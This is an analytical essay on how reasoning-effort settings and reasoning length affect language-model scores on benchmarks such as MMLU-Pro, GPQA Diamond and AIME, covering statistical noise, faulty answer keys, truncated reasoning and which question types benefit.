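The scores are better at the lower of the two levels. GPT-5.2 had a TES of 1.333 on MMLU-Pro at medium, and GPT-5.5 had 1.147 on GPQA Diamond at high. Both scores meet the paper's criterion for highly efficient reasoning, on the two benchmarks it classifies as knowledge recall. The paper's results are stronger evidence against using maximum effort on such questions than against using reasoning at all.

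### GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro, worked backwards

The paper gives efficiency scores (TES) for GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro but not the gains and token counts behind them, which we can calculate with simple algebra. GPT-5.2's TES was 1.333 at medium effort and 0.303 at xhigh. Going from medium to xhigh added 1.5 points and had a "marginal TES" of 0.256.

If marginal TES is the gain from the step divided by the token multiple of the step, then xhigh used 1.5 ÷ 0.256, or about 5.9, times as many tokens as medium. Let g be the gain at medium over no reasoning, and m the token multiple at medium. Then

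g ÷ m = 1.333 and (g + 1.5) ÷ (5.9 × m) = 0.303

Medium effort raises accuracy by about 4.5 points and uses 3.4 times the tokens, while xhigh raises it by about 6 points and uses 20 times the tokens. These figures are derived from rounded published numbers, so they are imprecise, and the true multiple at medium could be between 3.1 and 3.8.

Copies of Artificial Analysis' scores support the result. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* lists an MMLU-Pro score of 81.4% (printed as "814%", without the decimal point), and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* lists 87.4%. The 6.0-point difference matches the algebra. The sixfold increase in tokens is also plausible, because Artificial Analysis' speed measurements show a similar increase in the wait before GPT-5.2 starts its answer, from 7.7 seconds at medium effort to 46.3 at xhigh, or about six times.

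On MMLU-Pro, gaining the first 4.5 points took an additional 2.4 times the baseline's tokens, and gaining the last 1.5 points took more than 16 times the baseline's tokens.

GPT-5.2's published scores on AIME 2025 are 51% without reasoning and 99% at xhigh. By the same calculation, medium effort added about 45 points over no reasoning for five to six times the tokens, and xhigh added about 48 points for 13 times the tokens. The mathematics score therefore also flattened after medium, rising only 2.3 more points by xhigh. The two tests differ mainly in the gain from no reasoning to medium, which was ten times as large in mathematics.

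### Room to improve

TES is limited by how much a model's score can rise, which is a weakness on knowledge tests where the model already does well without reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 81.4% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning, so it could gain at most 18.6 points. At xhigh, with 20 times the tokens, even a perfect score would have given it a TES of about 0.9, too low to count as highly efficient. On AIME, where 49 points were available, a perfect score at xhigh would have given a TES of almost 4.

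Wani and colleagues acknowledge that high baselines compress the score and leave a correction to future work. One simple correction is to calculate the share of the baseline's mistakes that reasoning removed. The table below does this for the published scores, going from the lowest listed effort level to the highest. The general-knowledge column uses MMLU for gpt-oss and MMLU-Pro for the others. The mathematics column uses AIME 2025 for every model except DeepSeek, for which it uses the February 2026 round of HMMT, another mathematics competition.

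| Model | Levels | General knowledge | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high | 25% | 34% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | low to high | 29% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none to max | 19% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none to max | 27% | 63% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | none to xhigh | 32% | 66% | 98% |

For all five models, reasoning removes nearly all the mistakes in competition mathematics, between a third and two thirds of those on GPQA Diamond, and a third or less of those on the general-knowledge tests. High baselines therefore cannot fully explain the small gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Some of the remaining mistakes could be errors in the answer keys, which more reasoning would not fix, but the pattern broadly supports Wani and colleagues' view that the kind of task affects how much reasoning helps.

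DeepSeek's results on SimpleQA Verified cast doubt on their explanation that more thinking cannot recover facts. If that were true, extra effort should help least on short-answer tests like this one, which offer no options to eliminate and require little calculation. V4 Flash scored 23.1% with no reasoning, 28.9% at high effort and 34.1% at max. V4 Pro gained only 1.2 points from none to high, from 45.0% to 46.2%, but then rose to 57.9% at max. On Chinese-SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, each model gained less than two points at high and about six more at max.

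Model size still mattered more than effort on these questions. V4 Flash at max effort scored 11 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than V4 Pro did with reasoning off. DeepSeek would expect this, since larger models retain more of what they learn in training. But both models had stored answers that they failed to give at high effort, and neither model's accuracy had levelled off by max effort on the purest test of recall in DeepSeek's results.

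## How much of the plateau comes from the test itself

A model's score can level off because extra reasoning no longer helps or because the test can't measure the improvement. Small tests can't reliably detect differences of a few points, and if the answer key has errors, a model that answers every question correctly will still score below 100%. Multiple-choice options, output limits and questions the model saw in training can also make the gains from extra reasoning look smaller.

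### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 90% on GPQA Diamond the standard error is 2.1 points, so the model's accuracy on the wider pool could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The formula gives these margins for one attempt per question:

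| Test | Questions | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| HLE-Diamond, knowledge half | 500 | 58% | ±4.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 55% | ±2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 87% | ±0.6 points |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 90% | ±0.5 points |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but OpenAI's MMLU results in 14 languages come from translations of the same questions. Miller found that accounting for this kind of repetition nearly doubled the standard error on a translated mathematics test.

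### Comparing two levels on the same questions

A model usually gets most of the same questions right at two effort levels, so the difference between its two scores can be measured more precisely than either score alone. Suppose a model gets 178 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right at medium effort. At high effort it corrects seven of its mistakes but makes five new ones, so it gains two questions, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of that gain depends almost entirely on the 12 results that changed, and is about √12 / 198, or 1.7 percentage points.

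The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from −2.4 to +4.4 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as separate experiments would give a standard error of 3.0 points and a much wider interval. Even with pairing, the result is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss. At least ten of the 12 changed questions would have to favor high effort for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

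Two published totals do not show which questions had different results, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score.

By this rule, the changes of +0.3 and −1.7 points at the top effort levels on GPQA Diamond are well within the noise. If OpenAI asked each question once, gpt-oss-120b's six-point gain from low to medium effort is also just within the noise, but its 13-point gain from low to high is not. At 90% accuracy, a test would need about 3,500 questions for a one-point gain to reach the edge of the interval.

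MMLU-Pro has enough questions to detect much smaller changes than GPQA Diamond, where scores could look flat between two effort levels despite a true gain of three or four points. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 1.5 points between medium and xhigh effort, which is more than chance would explain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 0.3 points from low to high, so its true gain is probably less than one point. The flat curve on MMLU-Pro is therefore good evidence that more effort adds little on that test.

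### What repeated runs fix

Part of the error in a measured score comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. The rest comes from the choice of questions. If error is measured as variance (the square of the standard error), asking each question K times divides the first part by K and doesn't change the second.

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds. Five attempts at GPQA Diamond produce 990 answers to only 198 questions, so using n = 990 in the formula would give an interval that is too narrow (±1.9 points at 90% accuracy).

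Averaging repeated runs helps more when the tester also pairs the results, comparing them question by question, because pairing removes much of the error that comes from variation in question difficulty. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that without either technique, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a statistically significant result. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing and averaging several runs at each effort level could therefore detect differences between levels on GPQA Diamond that single runs miss.

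### Wrong and disputed answer keys

The best GPQA Diamond scores are close together, even across developers. In Vals AI's final results, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. A model that scores 96% gets eight questions wrong. More reasoning effort would have to correct six of those mistakes without causing new ones for a single run to show a statistically significant gain. That may be impossible if the answer key is wrong for some of the eight questions.

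*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong answer keys by comparing the answers of 114 models. On a sound question, stronger models agree with the key more often. If they agree with it less often because they converge on another option, the key is suspect. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it assessed. If all six keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97.0%, less than a percentage point above GPT-6 Astra's best result.

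However, Land and Bikel did not try to confirm that the six flagged GPQA questions contain errors, because that takes specialist knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a study of interrupted reasoning, warns that models may agree on a wrong answer because they share a gap in knowledge. That study checked three GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong answer key for only one. The second was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

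Researchers who rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand estimated that 6.49% contain errors overall, and 57% in virology. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b misses 10% of MMLU questions, so faulty questions could account for more than half of its remaining wrong answers.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure for MMLU-Pro. It used language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions. The models flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having more than one correct option, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the answer marked correct is "zero", but another option, added by a language model, is "does not change".

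If the 22% figure were accurate, a perfect solver that picked at random between two correct options would score 89%. That is about the same as the best models, though the match may be a coincidence. The best judges agreed with human reviewers on only about four in five decisions about writing flaws, so the true share could be quite different.

Humanity's Last Exam has more serious problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions, with help from models. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys, because some revisions affected only the reference explanation, which graders ignore.

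On the text-only questions, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Dividing the first gain by the second implies that these questions make up about 26% of the text-only set. The exam's developers found a lower rate, about 18%, when they had experts recheck a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions.

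Faulty answer keys make the gain from each increase in effort look smaller. If correct answers are marked wrong on a quarter of the questions, a real gain of four points appears as three. But this doesn't make later gains smaller than earlier ones until the model is running out of questions it can still get right. Models are plausibly at that point on GPQA Diamond and MMLU. This is harder to judge for Humanity's Last Exam because nobody knows how many of the 689 uncertain questions are sound.

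### What answer options add

Guessing also makes gains look smaller. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. When k rises 10 points, from 60% to 70%, the score rises only 7.5 points, from 70% to 77.5%. Elimination can make gains look larger, because a model that uses extra reasoning to rule out two wrong options doubles its chance of guessing correctly, even though it still doesn't know the answer.

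Models can also do surprisingly well without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on the answer options alone, using 1,000 questions from each of three tests, including MMLU. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for up to 55.7% of questions from ARC, a school science test. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test when models saw only the options, and in 25 when they saw the full question.

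The team also ran GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Longer reasoning barely raised accuracy when the models saw only the answer options. It did not significantly raise accuracy on the full questions either, so low effort already gave these three models most of the benefit.

Some of the shortcuts were crude. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. This stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, models recalled facts about the options or worked out the missing question. In a sample of ARC answers where models tried to infer the question, they had reconstructed it in 83% of the correct cases and 9% of the incorrect ones.

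Clues in the answer options therefore raise scores at every effort level and leave less room for reasoning to improve them. They probably don't explain much of the change in scores between levels.

### Replies that hit the output limit

At higher effort, more replies reach the output limit before the model has answered. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns that such replies score zero. Suppose higher effort raises accuracy on finished replies from 90% to 92%, but the limit cuts off 3% of replies, compared with none at lower effort. The reported score then falls from 90% to about 89%.

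Output limits can lower scores substantially. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond with an output limit and found a readable answer in only 95 of 198 replies. Of those, 82 were correct, which would have meant a score of 41%. After the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens and the remaining questions were asked again, only 13 had no answer and the final score was 80.8%. The model was right on about 86% of the questions it answered. Vals AI's 95.45% is for a preview version of the same model, under a different set-up.

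Cut-offs can also distort the shape of a curve. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5 at medium effort ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of binary addition problems, depending on the format. It ran out most often on problems of intermediate size, so it appeared to do worse on them than on some larger ones. Leaving out unfinished replies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for it.

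A better check is to raise the token limit until the results stop changing. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 results and harmed none. In a separate experiment, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left 99.47% of results unchanged.

### Questions the model has seen before

If a test question was in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that this can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. More effort may then improve accuracy less, since the model can give a memorized answer at low effort.

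Estimates of how many test questions appear online depend on the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions in public text. Balepur and colleagues, whose BenchMarker tool searches the web for exact or nearly exact copies, found 45% of MMLU questions and 24% of MMLU-Pro questions. Finding a question online does not prove that a model trained on it, but the ten models in their study averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the rest. The questions found online may also have been easier. On several other tests, models did slightly worse on the questions that were online.

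Rewording questions gives more direct evidence. In the study that produced the 13.8% figure, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points when 100 MMLU questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. Indirect wording can also make a question harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. None of these figures compares effort levels, but a tester could do so by plotting accuracy against effort separately for questions that appear online and questions that do not.

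### What a report should state

*Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, points out that testers make choices at every stage that can change the result. Inspect's *GPQA* page, part of the documentation for a testing toolkit, gives the number of questions, the number of runs and the standard error beside each score. A comparison of effort levels needs more:

- the exact model and effort setting, with the average number of reasoning tokens and answer tokens at each level
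- the version of the test, the number of questions and the number of attempts at each
- the standard error of each score, and the number of questions gained and lost between levels
- the output limit, the share of replies that reached it and how the grader treated them
- the prompt, the sampling settings, any tools the model could use and the grading rule
- the result with and without questions whose answer keys are in doubt

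## What a model can answer when its reasoning is cut short

Effort levels give only a few points on the accuracy curve, and each comes from a separate set of runs. Researchers can measure the curve in more detail by stopping a single run at several points and checking what the model would answer at each. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) applies this method to three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models, using all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 500 MMLU-Pro questions from its 14 subject areas.

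### Stopping a run partway

The team let each model reason with no warning of a limit. They then kept only the first 512 tokens of that reasoning, closed the reasoning block, and checked which option letter was most likely to come next. They repeated this at 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and with no reasoning. If a run had finished before a cut-off, they used its final answer.

In a separate check on finished reasoning, this method gave the same answer as the model at least 98% of the time. The table shows percent accuracy at the main cut-offs. The gpt-oss models presumably ran at their default medium effort, since their scores here are close to the team's other medium-effort results.

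| Test | Model | No reasoning | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 39.0 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 52.6 | 65.1 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | gpt-oss-20b | 43.4 | 64.1 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | gpt-oss-120b | 48.4 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
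| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-14B | 37.4 | 42.4 | 53.5 | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-20b | 40.9 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-120b | 38.9 | 51.5 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 69.7 |

To test whether longer reasoning helps just by adding computation, whatever the text says, the team replaced the partial reasoning with other text of the same length. Averaged over the cut-offs, Qwen3-14B scored 52% with its own reasoning, 43% with the same tokens in random order, 39% with random tokens and 34% with reasoning about a different question. Scores for gpt-oss-20b followed the same order, from 39% with its own reasoning to 21% with reasoning about a different question.

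The gains therefore depend on the content of the reasoning, not just the extra tokens. Shuffled reasoning probably did better than random tokens because it still contained useful terms from the question. Reasoning about another question may have done worst because it pointed towards that question's answer.

### How much each doubling adds

Raising Qwen3-14B's reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improves its accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 10.8 points, an average of 5.4 per doubling. Raising the limit again to 8,192 tokens adds 5.8 points, an average of 2.9 per doubling. Letting every run finish adds only 0.2 points, or one question out of 500.

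The gain per doubling halves here and then almost disappears, whereas OpenAI described a roughly constant gain per doubling for gpt-oss on most tasks. The slowdown is much steeper per token, with the gain falling from about 7 points per thousand tokens between 512 and 2,048 tokens to 0.9 points per thousand between 2,048 and 8,192.

The gain per doubling also shrinks for the other models on MMLU-Pro, and for three of the five on GPQA Diamond, all but the two smallest Qwen models. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B gains 3 points per doubling up to 2,048 tokens and 7 per doubling from there to 8,192. A small model may need a few thousand tokens of reasoning before its accuracy on hard questions improves much, so a test that stopped at 2,048 would miss most of the benefit.

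The point where accuracy levels off also depends on how long the model usually reasons. By 2,048 tokens, gpt-oss-120b had finished 96% of its MMLU-Pro runs and had almost reached its final score, while Qwen3-14B had finished only 69% of its runs. The two model families split text into tokens differently, so their token counts are not exactly comparable, but the gap in finished runs is too large for that to explain much of it.

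### Why the longest runs score worst

Long reasoning looks very different when finished runs are sorted by length. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro.

| Length of the full run | Questions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 tokens | 97 | 92% |
| 513 to 2,048 | 248 | 75% |
| 2,049 to 8,192 | 126 | 73% |
| Over 8,192 | 29 | 55% |

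The model reasons longest on the questions it finds hardest, so long reasoning looks harmful in this table. On the 155 questions where it was still reasoning after 2,048 tokens, it would have scored 50% if it had answered then, but it scored 70% when it finished. The longer reasoning therefore helped on these questions, even though the model still scored lower on them than on the ones it answered quickly.

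The same was true of much longer runs on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-14B was still reasoning on 37 questions after 8,192 tokens. It would have got 11 of them right if it had answered then, barely better than guessing, but it got 18 right when it finished. With so few questions, the size of that gain is uncertain.

A similar mistake is to measure accuracy only on the runs that are still going at each cut-off. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the full set of questions rises by almost 17 points with more reasoning, but accuracy on the unfinished runs is 52% at 512 tokens, 50% at 2,048 and 52% at 8,192. The model finishes the easier questions sooner, so the questions left at each later cut-off are harder.

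*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested how well the question alone predicts whether a model will succeed. Across 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning text ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 87% of the time. In a related test, signals from the first four tokens of reasoning seemed to predict success almost as well, at 85%, but they did no better than chance when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. A claim that long reasoning causes errors needs the same kind of comparison, between longer and shorter attempts at one question.

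Some long runs gain little from more tokens. Bulut gave two small models mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty and raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Among the problems in one group that a model could not solve almost at once, the share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that many runs enter endless loops that use up the whole token budget without improving accuracy. The runs still unfinished at a late cut-off are thus a mixture of attempts at hard questions that the model may still solve and loops that will never produce an answer.

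### Finished low effort against unfinished high effort

Carlon and colleagues also compared effort levels at equal length, cutting off gpt-oss's high-effort reasoning on each question at the number of tokens the model had used to finish at low or medium effort. The finished reasoning scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.5% at low effort and 49.2% with high-effort reasoning cut to the same length.

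The comparison favours the lower level, because its runs always finish and most high-effort runs do not. The team therefore also stopped every run at 512 tokens. Lower effort still led by 3 to 19 points, but the lead came mostly from questions where it had finished and high effort had not. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, those questions accounted for 15.8 points of the 19-point lead. Where both runs were unfinished, no difference was statistically clear.

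Low effort thus reaches an answer sooner, but there is little sign that its unfinished reasoning is better than high effort's. High effort can still be more accurate if it finishes, as OpenAI's published scores for these models show. A user who has to limit tokens is therefore better off choosing a lower effort level than cutting off a high-effort run.

The effort setting affects the reasoning from the start. In its opening tokens, gpt-oss-20b wrote more digits and mathematical symbols at low effort and mentioned alternative strategies more often at high effort. A simple text classifier identified the effort level from the first 64 tokens about 70% of the time, versus 33% by chance.

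When the model finished reasoning, its answers were more accurate than when it was cut short, but also more overconfident when wrong. In 21% to 36% of the finished low- and medium-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000. This happened in 0.2% to 12% of the unfinished high-effort runs. So even after the model has finished reasoning, a high probability is weak evidence that its answer is right.

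Unfinished reasoning was even less useful on Omni-MATH-2, a set of mathematics problems without answer options. Completed lower-effort runs beat high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length by 34 to 42 points. A partial calculation often doesn't help much when the model has no options to guess from.

### Asking for an early answer

An instruction in the prompt can also make a model answer sooner. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." They ran the model eight times on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions.

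With a cut-off at 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. The median full run fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens, and the share of runs that finished before the cut-off rose from 20% to 36%. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points even where neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have also improved the unfinished reasoning.

The benefit shrank as the token limit rose. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1.0 point, which could be chance. In a separate set of runs, the instruction lowered accuracy by 2.1 points at 8,192 tokens and 2.7 points at 16,384. It made no clear difference on GPQA Diamond at any limit. Asking for a quick answer therefore improves accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the limit is very tight, but lowers it when the model has enough tokens to finish.

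Stating a token limit in the prompt worked less well. Telling Qwen3-14B its limit and asking it to adapt its strategy shortened its typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, its median length was about 880 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and about 900 with a limit of 16,384. Unlike models trained to follow a requested budget, Qwen3-14B had not learned to do so.

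### When the answer stops changing

Other researchers have looked for the point in a model's reasoning after which its answer stays the same. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) expresses this point as a share of the full reasoning, so an answer that stops changing at the seventh of ten parts has a ratio of 0.7. Models often reached this point early.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, asked models for an answer after every sentence of reasoning. On MMLU-Pro questions, which they cut to four options, 50% to 68% of the answers given before any reasoning never changed. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, only 8% to 31% never changed. Guessing among four options probably explains part of that difference.

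This is consistent with the large gains that Carlon and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning can leave half the answers unchanged and still raise accuracy a lot by correcting many of the others. The unchanged answers are not necessarily correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer before and after reasoning.

On the multiple-choice questions, the models wrote another 280 to 660 tokens on average after their answer last changed. For gpt-oss-20b, this average rose from 284 tokens at medium effort to 584 at high, so much of the extra text at high effort came after the answer had settled. On GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a mathematics competition, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change.

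*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer contrast between recall and multi-step questions. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity during reasoning. On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe predicted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with high accuracy almost from the start. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy began near chance and rose gradually.

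Even within a single knowledge test such as MMLU, only some questions benefit from reasoning. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then changed its prediction when the model's reasoning identified that the question specified Python 3.

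Model size also matters. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models related to DeepSeek-R1 on the same MMLU questions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need to reason for a long time to settle a question that a large model answers from memory.

Models often settle on an answer early in mathematics too. *Settle* (2026) reports that 84% to 88% of runs on a set of 500 problems reached a correct answer early and kept it. The median point at which those runs reached the answer was between 19% and 32% of the way through.

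### Why stopping early still loses answers

These measurements suggest that users could save many tokens by stopping a model once its answer has settled, but it is hard to know when that has happened. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B for an answer after every 2,048 tokens on 3,551 questions in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Between 54% and 64% of its reasoning came after the answer had settled. Stopping each run at exactly that point would have produced the same answers with less than half the tokens.

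But that point can only be identified after the model has finished reasoning. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points, because the model would have changed some of those answers later. Probes do better but still lose some accuracy. With them, Boppana and colleagues could save 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA Diamond while keeping 97% of its original accuracy.

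Training can remove some of the unnecessary text instead. Lorup fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mainly on the model's own shortest correct answers. On 5,432 MMLU-Pro questions, the average response fell from 10,300 tokens to 6,600, while accuracy barely changed, from 82.9% to 82.6%. On the questions where Lorup tracked the answers, 86% of the reasoning tokens saved had come after the answer stopped changing.

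The shorter reasoning reduced accuracy on harder problems. When Lorup let both versions continue to 80,000 tokens on 1,276 difficult questions, the fine-tuned model solved 25 fewer, with competition mathematics accounting for 15 of those.

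## Which questions gain: calculation, diagnosis and plain recall

If reasoning raises the average score on a mixed test by four points, accuracy may have risen a little on every kind of question, or by 20 points on a fifth of the questions and not at all on the rest. The difference matters to anyone whose questions are mostly of one kind. Researchers have therefore sorted test questions by content, first by whether they involve mathematics and later, mostly in medicine, by whether they call for recall or reasoning.

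### Equals signs on MMLU

The best-known result comes from language models with no special training in reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared direct answers with chain of thought (CoT), in which the prompt tells the model to think step by step. The study tested 14 models on 20 datasets and collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 published papers.

In the published comparisons, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without, a difference that Sprague and colleagues do not count as a success. Writing out steps also uses more computation than answering directly, so a fair comparison could be with several direct answers combined, using the same amount of computation.

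Step-by-step reasoning also raised scores on MMLU, which covers far more than mathematics. But the team found that as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On the rest, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as step-by-step ones. Most of the gain on MMLU-Pro also came from questions with an equals sign. The iodine-131 question would probably count as one of these, since a model working it out is likely to write 24 / 8 = 3.

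An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics because its presence depends partly on what the model writes, so the same question can count as mathematical for one model and not for another. But a further experiment suggests why calculation matters so much. Models turned mathematics and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. On many datasets, having a plan explained only a small part of the improvement over direct answers. Working through it helped more, and running it in software usually helped most. Writing out steps therefore seems to help mainly with carrying out computations, which recall questions, such as which gland makes a certain hormone, don't require.

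Some questions without mathematics did benefit. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions combine several everyday facts. Across 13 datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a significant gain. Fewer than half of those gains were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

### Results by subject

Scores for individual subjects broadly agree with the equals-sign result. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares fast answers with slow, reasoned ones on MMLU. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, slow answers were less accurate in 13 of 17 subjects from medicine, psychology, law, history and similar fields, more accurate in two and equally accurate in two. The largest drop was in virology, from 54% to 46%, but reviewers found errors in more than half of MMLU's virology questions.

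*Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) used prompts that made GPT-4o mini reflect before answering 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. With the more elaborate version of the method, reflection corrected 77 wrong answers in mathematics and made 24 right answers wrong. In physics it corrected 46 and made 14 wrong. In law it corrected 16 and made 34 wrong, which lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 28.0%. The gains in mathematics and physics are far too large to be chance. The loss in law is less certain, because with 14 subjects there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a difference that large by luck.

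Both of these studies used ordinary models with special prompts. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, gives GPQA Diamond scores by subject for models trained to reason. The team ran five reasoning models and four conventional ones five times each. All the reasoning models scored more than 25% higher on the 86 physics questions than on the 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. The team suggests that many physics problems break down into several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on specialist knowledge.

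That fits the equals-sign result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between subjects could come from harder chemistry questions rather than from how much reasoning helps. Biology has so few questions that each one is worth five points. The reasoning models also wrote more tokens on chemistry than on physics, and Balachandran and colleagues conclude from this that longer reasoning does not lead to higher accuracy in chemistry. But harder questions could explain both the lower scores and the longer reasoning, as they did for Qwen3-14B's longest runs.

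The same study argues that reasoning training added little on GPQA beyond what a conventional model could already do. GPT-4o got 74.2% of the questions right at least once in five attempts, close to the 77.7% average of the best reasoning model, o3-mini. But blind guessing among four options would score 76% by the same measure, so GPT-4o's result is weak evidence of what it knew.

### Medical exams at different settings

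Medical exams are a better test of whether reasoning helps on questions that aren't mathematical. Few of their questions need much calculation, examiners publish answer keys, and several teams have run the same model at different settings.

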